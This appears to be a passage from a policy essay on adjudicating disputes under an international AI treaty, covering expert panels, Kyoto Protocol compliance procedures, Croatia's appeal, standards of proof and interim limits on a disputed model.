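If the inspector reversed no verdicts, the grader may have been right every time, or the inspector may have approved whatever the grader produced. To find out which, State A could pick a result graded as a success during the hearing and ask the inspector to open the record and point to the decisive step. It could also start from the list of scores that humans changed.

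### What if the human only reads out the machine's report?

A sceptic might say that none of this makes the finding a human one, because one agent could write the report and another could prepare answers for the inspector to read aloud. The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar concern in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By analogy, 116 verdicts that an inspector signed without checking would not be a human judgement.

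A duty to answer questions can expose this, though it cannot prevent it. An inspector can rehearse a speech about the grader's accuracy, but will find it much harder to trace a password through an unfamiliar transcript while State A's engineers watch. Walløe was a serious scientist who knew the field well, yet a few questions showed that he could not explain Japan's figures. Inspectors may also misremember or rationalise their reasons, so State A should check their answers against the records.

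A confident inspector may be wrong, and a nervous one may answer questions badly despite being right, so the treaty should let inspectors correct or complete their answers in writing within a few days. A powerful state might also try to intimidate inspectors. Walløe told the Court that other scientists might be unwilling to testify because of the harassment they could face. Closed sessions and a limit on the hours of questioning would reduce that risk and protect the held-out tasks.

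The inspectorate should remove attempt 73 from the 116 if neither the inspector nor a colleague can show from the records why it succeeded.

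## Who should decide a contested finding, and how fast?

A standing panel of independent experts should decide whether State A's model broke the limit, and the council of member states should decide only what to do about it. The panel should normally need about two months. In the meantime, State A should have to accept temporary limits on the disputed model, because a guilty state could otherwise finish training it or move it out of reach before the panel rules.

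### Four possible deciders

A treaty could give the decision to the inspectorate, a political board of states, a standing expert panel or an arbitral tribunal (a small court set up for one dispute). The ratings below are judgements, since no AI treaty has tried any of these options.

| Decider | Independence | Technical skill | Speed | How a powerful state could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Low, because it would judge its own tests | High | Days or weeks | Refuse access or cut funding |
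| Political board | Low, because members answer to their governments | Low without outside advice | Weeks | Collect votes or use a veto |
| Standing expert panel | High if members serve as individuals | High | Weeks | Block appointments |
| Arbitral tribunal | High | Depends on the arbitrators | Months | Refuse to name an arbitrator |

The inspectorate should have the first chance to correct a mistake, since it can do so fastest. It should not have the last word.

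A political board may also see only part of the evidence. Under *Article X* of Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, inspectors give the Executive Council only the information "pertinent to the treaty". That protects the inspected state's secrets, but the Council would then judge State A on evidence its accusers had selected.

Arbitrators are better for legal questions, such as whether a model "solves" a task when it completes only part of it. But appointing them takes time, and states may not let them decide the most important question. The IAEA's model agreement, for example, excludes the Board's most damaging finding from arbitration.

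A standing panel exists before anyone makes an accusation, so State A and its rivals cannot choose its members to suit the case. The main danger is that a government blocks new appointments until the panel can no longer hear cases, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. A treaty could prevent this by keeping members in office until their successors take office.

### How the Kyoto Protocol judged states

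The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission credits. It gave the final decision on a violation to an enforcement branch of ten people who had legal experience and served as individuals, whereas most environmental treaties leave that decision to a meeting of governments. Teams of experts from different countries reviewed each country's emissions figures and referred any problem to the branch.

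The United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) is the Kyoto Protocol's parent treaty, and its *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* sets out the steps for deciding a contested finding. A faster version of these steps applied to disputes about a country's right to trade credits.

| Step | Ordinary deadline | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| The branch checks that the question has enough evidence behind it and is not trivial | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
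| The country replies in writing | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The branch holds a hearing if the country wants one | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| The branch adopts a preliminary finding | 4 weeks after the hearing | 2 weeks after the hearing, and at most 6 weeks after notifying the country |
| The country replies again | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The branch makes its final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| **Longest total** | **About 35 weeks** | **About 14 weeks** |

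The branch could extend these deadlines if a case warranted it. It had to give the country all the information it considered, let the country comment, and give reasons for both its preliminary finding and its final decision. The country could bring its own experts to the hearing, which was normally public, but could not attend the deliberations. If the country did not answer the preliminary finding in time, the branch had to confirm the finding at once.

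If the members could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others. With all ten voting, three members could prevent a finding, but no government had a veto.

A country could appeal to the yearly meeting of Kyoto's member states if it believed the branch had denied it due process and the decision related to its emissions target. Three-quarters of the states voting could override the decision, but they then had to return the case to the branch. UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) explains that this requirement kept a political body from making its own finding on compliance.

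State A's deadline should start only when it receives the inspectorate's records, because, unlike a Kyoto country, it would not already hold much of the evidence.

### Croatia's appeal

Croatia was the first country to use the right of appeal. Its emissions limit depended on what it had emitted in 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in other republics. In 2006, the member states of the parent convention let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure of 31.7 million. The expert reviewers questioned whether this addition counted under Kyoto.

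The enforcement branch ruled that it did not, because the convention and the Protocol had separate decision-making bodies, even though every Kyoto member also belonged to the convention. The branch took only three months to decide the case. According to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012), the reviewers finished their report on 26 August 2009, and the branch made its final decision on 26 November, after a hearing and two rounds of written argument. Croatia immediately lost its right to trade credits.

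In the appeal reproduced in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), Croatia said that the branch had relied on a 2006 remark by the European Union's delegation without explaining how it interpreted the remark or letting Croatia respond to that interpretation. Croatia also alleged that an alternate member of the branch, who had worked on the preliminary finding, had belonged to the same delegation. It complained of unequal treatment as well, because Slovenia and Iceland had used similar decisions under the convention without needing further approval.

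No body would rule on the complaint about unequal treatment. According to Croatia, the reviewers had said that the effect of such decisions was outside their mandate. The branch then said it had no mandate to decide whether the review process treated countries equally. State A could have the same problem if the inspectorate had cleared another country with the same score, so an AI treaty should expressly allow the panel to hear that complaint.

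Much of Croatia's appeal was about what the treaty meant, which the UNFCCC paper suggests was not a ground for appeal. It was also unclear whether Croatia could appeal at all. On the narrower of the paper's two readings, no country could appeal until the branch had ruled on compliance with an emissions target, and the reviews needed for that ruling would not finish before 2015.

The member states considered the appeal in late 2010 but did not finish, and they would not meet again for a year. In August 2011, Croatia told them it was dropping the case, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). It then submitted a plan to come into compliance. Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* records that the plan withdrew Croatia's disagreement with the reviewers. Croatia regained its trading rights in February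 2012, more than 26 months after losing them, and nobody ever ruled on whether it had received due process.

The branch's three-month decision is encouraging for State A, although the dispute was about law and nobody had to recheck a measurement. The appeal is a warning that if a finding stays in force during an appeal, the appeal body has to be able to meet within days. Three arbitrators from a standing list could do that, with the power to send a case back to the panel but not to rescore the test.

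An AI treaty should also require panel members to disclose past government roles before the hearing. The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee reported in 2010 that serving in a delegation was not in itself a conflict of interest, and that countries should raise any objection no later than the hearing. That deadline is fair only if the country can learn of the conflict in time to object.

### If there are only two parties

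A bilateral agreement, such as one between the United States and China, might have no inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues found that the two parties checked each other directly in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms in the Uppsala data on arms-control treaties. Without an inspectorate, one state would test the other's model, accuse that state and decide how to retaliate.

Each state has some reason to be fair, because it will want the same treatment when the other side tests its models. But this does not help them agree on whether attempt 73 succeeded. A joint commission with equal numbers from each side could discuss the evidence but would probably deadlock on the most important cases.

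When they sign the agreement, the two states could choose a laboratory in a third country to regrade the records or rerun the test if a finding is contested. The laboratory's answer could settle the factual question while leaving each state free to decide how to respond. If one side refused to cooperate, the laboratory should be able to continue with the other side's evidence and report the refusal. Great powers may reject even this arrangement. The accused state's main protection would then be the accuser's wish to preserve the agreement.

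### What would the inspectorate have to prove?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice applied the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, but added that the other side should cooperate by providing evidence it holds.

Under that approach, the inspectorate must prove the breach, but State A must support its own specific claims, for example that its model found a password in the task instructions. State A can do this only with the record of the attempt.

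The standard matters just as much. The table shows whether each of four possible standards would support a finding against State A at its original score, and if the panel rejects 8 or 16 of the 116 successes.

| Standard | 116 successes (58%) | 108 successes (54%) | 100 successes (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach is more likely than not | Yes | Yes | No |
| The whole 95% interval is above the limit | Yes | No | No |
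| The whole 99% interval is above the limit | No | No | No |
| The test cannot verify compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The top row assumes that every true success rate was equally plausible before the test. The bottom row counts compliance as verified only if the whole 95% interval is at or below 50%.)

State A's score of 58% would therefore meet a 95% standard but fail a 99% standard, because the 99% interval runs from 49% to 67%. The same score on about 260 tasks would meet both.

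The bottom row, which resembles the IAEA Board's standard, is the worst for State A, because disproving all 16 disputed successes would not be enough. The model would have to solve no more than 86 of the 200 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 49%, which complies with the treaty, would score that low only about 5% of the time.

Yet a political board has a reason to act when it is "unable to verify". The suspected state controls much of the evidence, and the weapon may exist by the time anyone can prove a breach. The board is trying to prevent that, so it may reasonably act on less evidence than a court would need. A court is right to require proof because it usually decides whether a state is legally responsible for what it has already done.

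The problem comes when other governments treat "unable to verify" as "guilty". An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring stronger evidence for more serious consequences. An inconclusive test would justify a larger one. Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach would justify short, reversible limits. A declaration of breach would require the 95% standard, and lasting penalties the 99% standard. State A's original score would support a declaration of breach but not a lasting penalty.

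### Could a violator use these rights to stall?

A guilty state would have the same rights to contest a finding as an innocent one. The Kyoto Protocol's ordinary compliance procedure could take 35 weeks, and a violator could replace the disputed model in that time. It could copy the model to a secret site much sooner.

The best answer is to limit what State A can do with the model during the dispute. The limits could require State A to stop training the model, keep its weights where inspectors can monitor them, and stop using it for hacking or to develop other models. State A could still use it for harmless tasks, such as translation. The European Union can already order interim measures against AI developers.

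Similar ideas have appeared in proposals for national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, outlines principles for American legislation. Amodei argues that the government should be able to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He says these decisions should go through a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

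Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given the state of the science of risk assessment. He is probably right, which makes it more important to settle who reviews the decision and by when. For State A, the timetable could look like this, though no existing treaty contains it:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A receives the preliminary finding and the records, and the temporary limits begin |
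| 3 | The panel hears State A on the limits and confirms, narrows or lifts them |
| 21 | State A submits its objections |
| 40 | The inspectorate answers them, and a neutral laboratory reports on any rescoring or rerun |
| 45 | The panel holds a hearing |
| 60 | The panel decides and gives reasons, and the temporary limits expire |

The panel could extend the timetable once, by 30 days, if a rerun took longer. If State A missed a deadline, the panel would decide on the evidence it had. If the inspectorate missed one, the limits would end. Without the second rule, the inspectorate could prolong a weak case just to keep the model out of use.

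Like a WTO panel, the expert panel should be able to draw conclusions against whichever side refuses access. If State A would not show its server logs for a particular week, the panel could infer that the logs supported the inspectorate's account of that week, though the refusal alone should not count as a breach.

These measures would work best against a state that is tempted to cheat once it has been accused. A state that planned its violation carefully may already have a hidden copy of the model, and neither limits on the declared copy nor shorter deadlines would stop it from using the hidden one, so the inspectorate would still need to search for undeclared computers.

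### What a halt could cost a compliant state

Two months may be a long time in AI development, and State A cannot recover that time if the panel clears it. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An accused government could make a similar argument about its own rivals and refuse to stop.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. That may reassure a country in the lead, but it does little to reassure one that is level with its rivals or behind them.

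How much a pause delays AI progress depends greatly on which work stops. Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. Lifland estimates that applying this to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain. Delaying the main training run of a new model by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

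These forecasts suggest that State A would lose much less if the limits covered only the disputed model and not the rest of its research, although the forecasts are not about treaty disputes. If a treaty also adopted a waiting period for all new models, the inspectorate could test each model during that period. A 60-day dispute might then add little delay to using the model in AI research, though State A would still lose other uses.

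The treaty could also make other states with similar models accept the same limits until the panel decides. That would protect State A's position, but it would give a state that had fallen behind a reason to provoke a dispute and hold everyone else back. A safer option is to give a cleared state extra computing time, paid for by the other members, and to make an accuser pay if it knowingly supplied false evidence. Neither measure would fully make up for losing a lead. The panel should therefore estimate on day 3 how much harm the model could do in the next two months, and let State A keep using it if the likely harm is small or the inspectorate can monitor its use.
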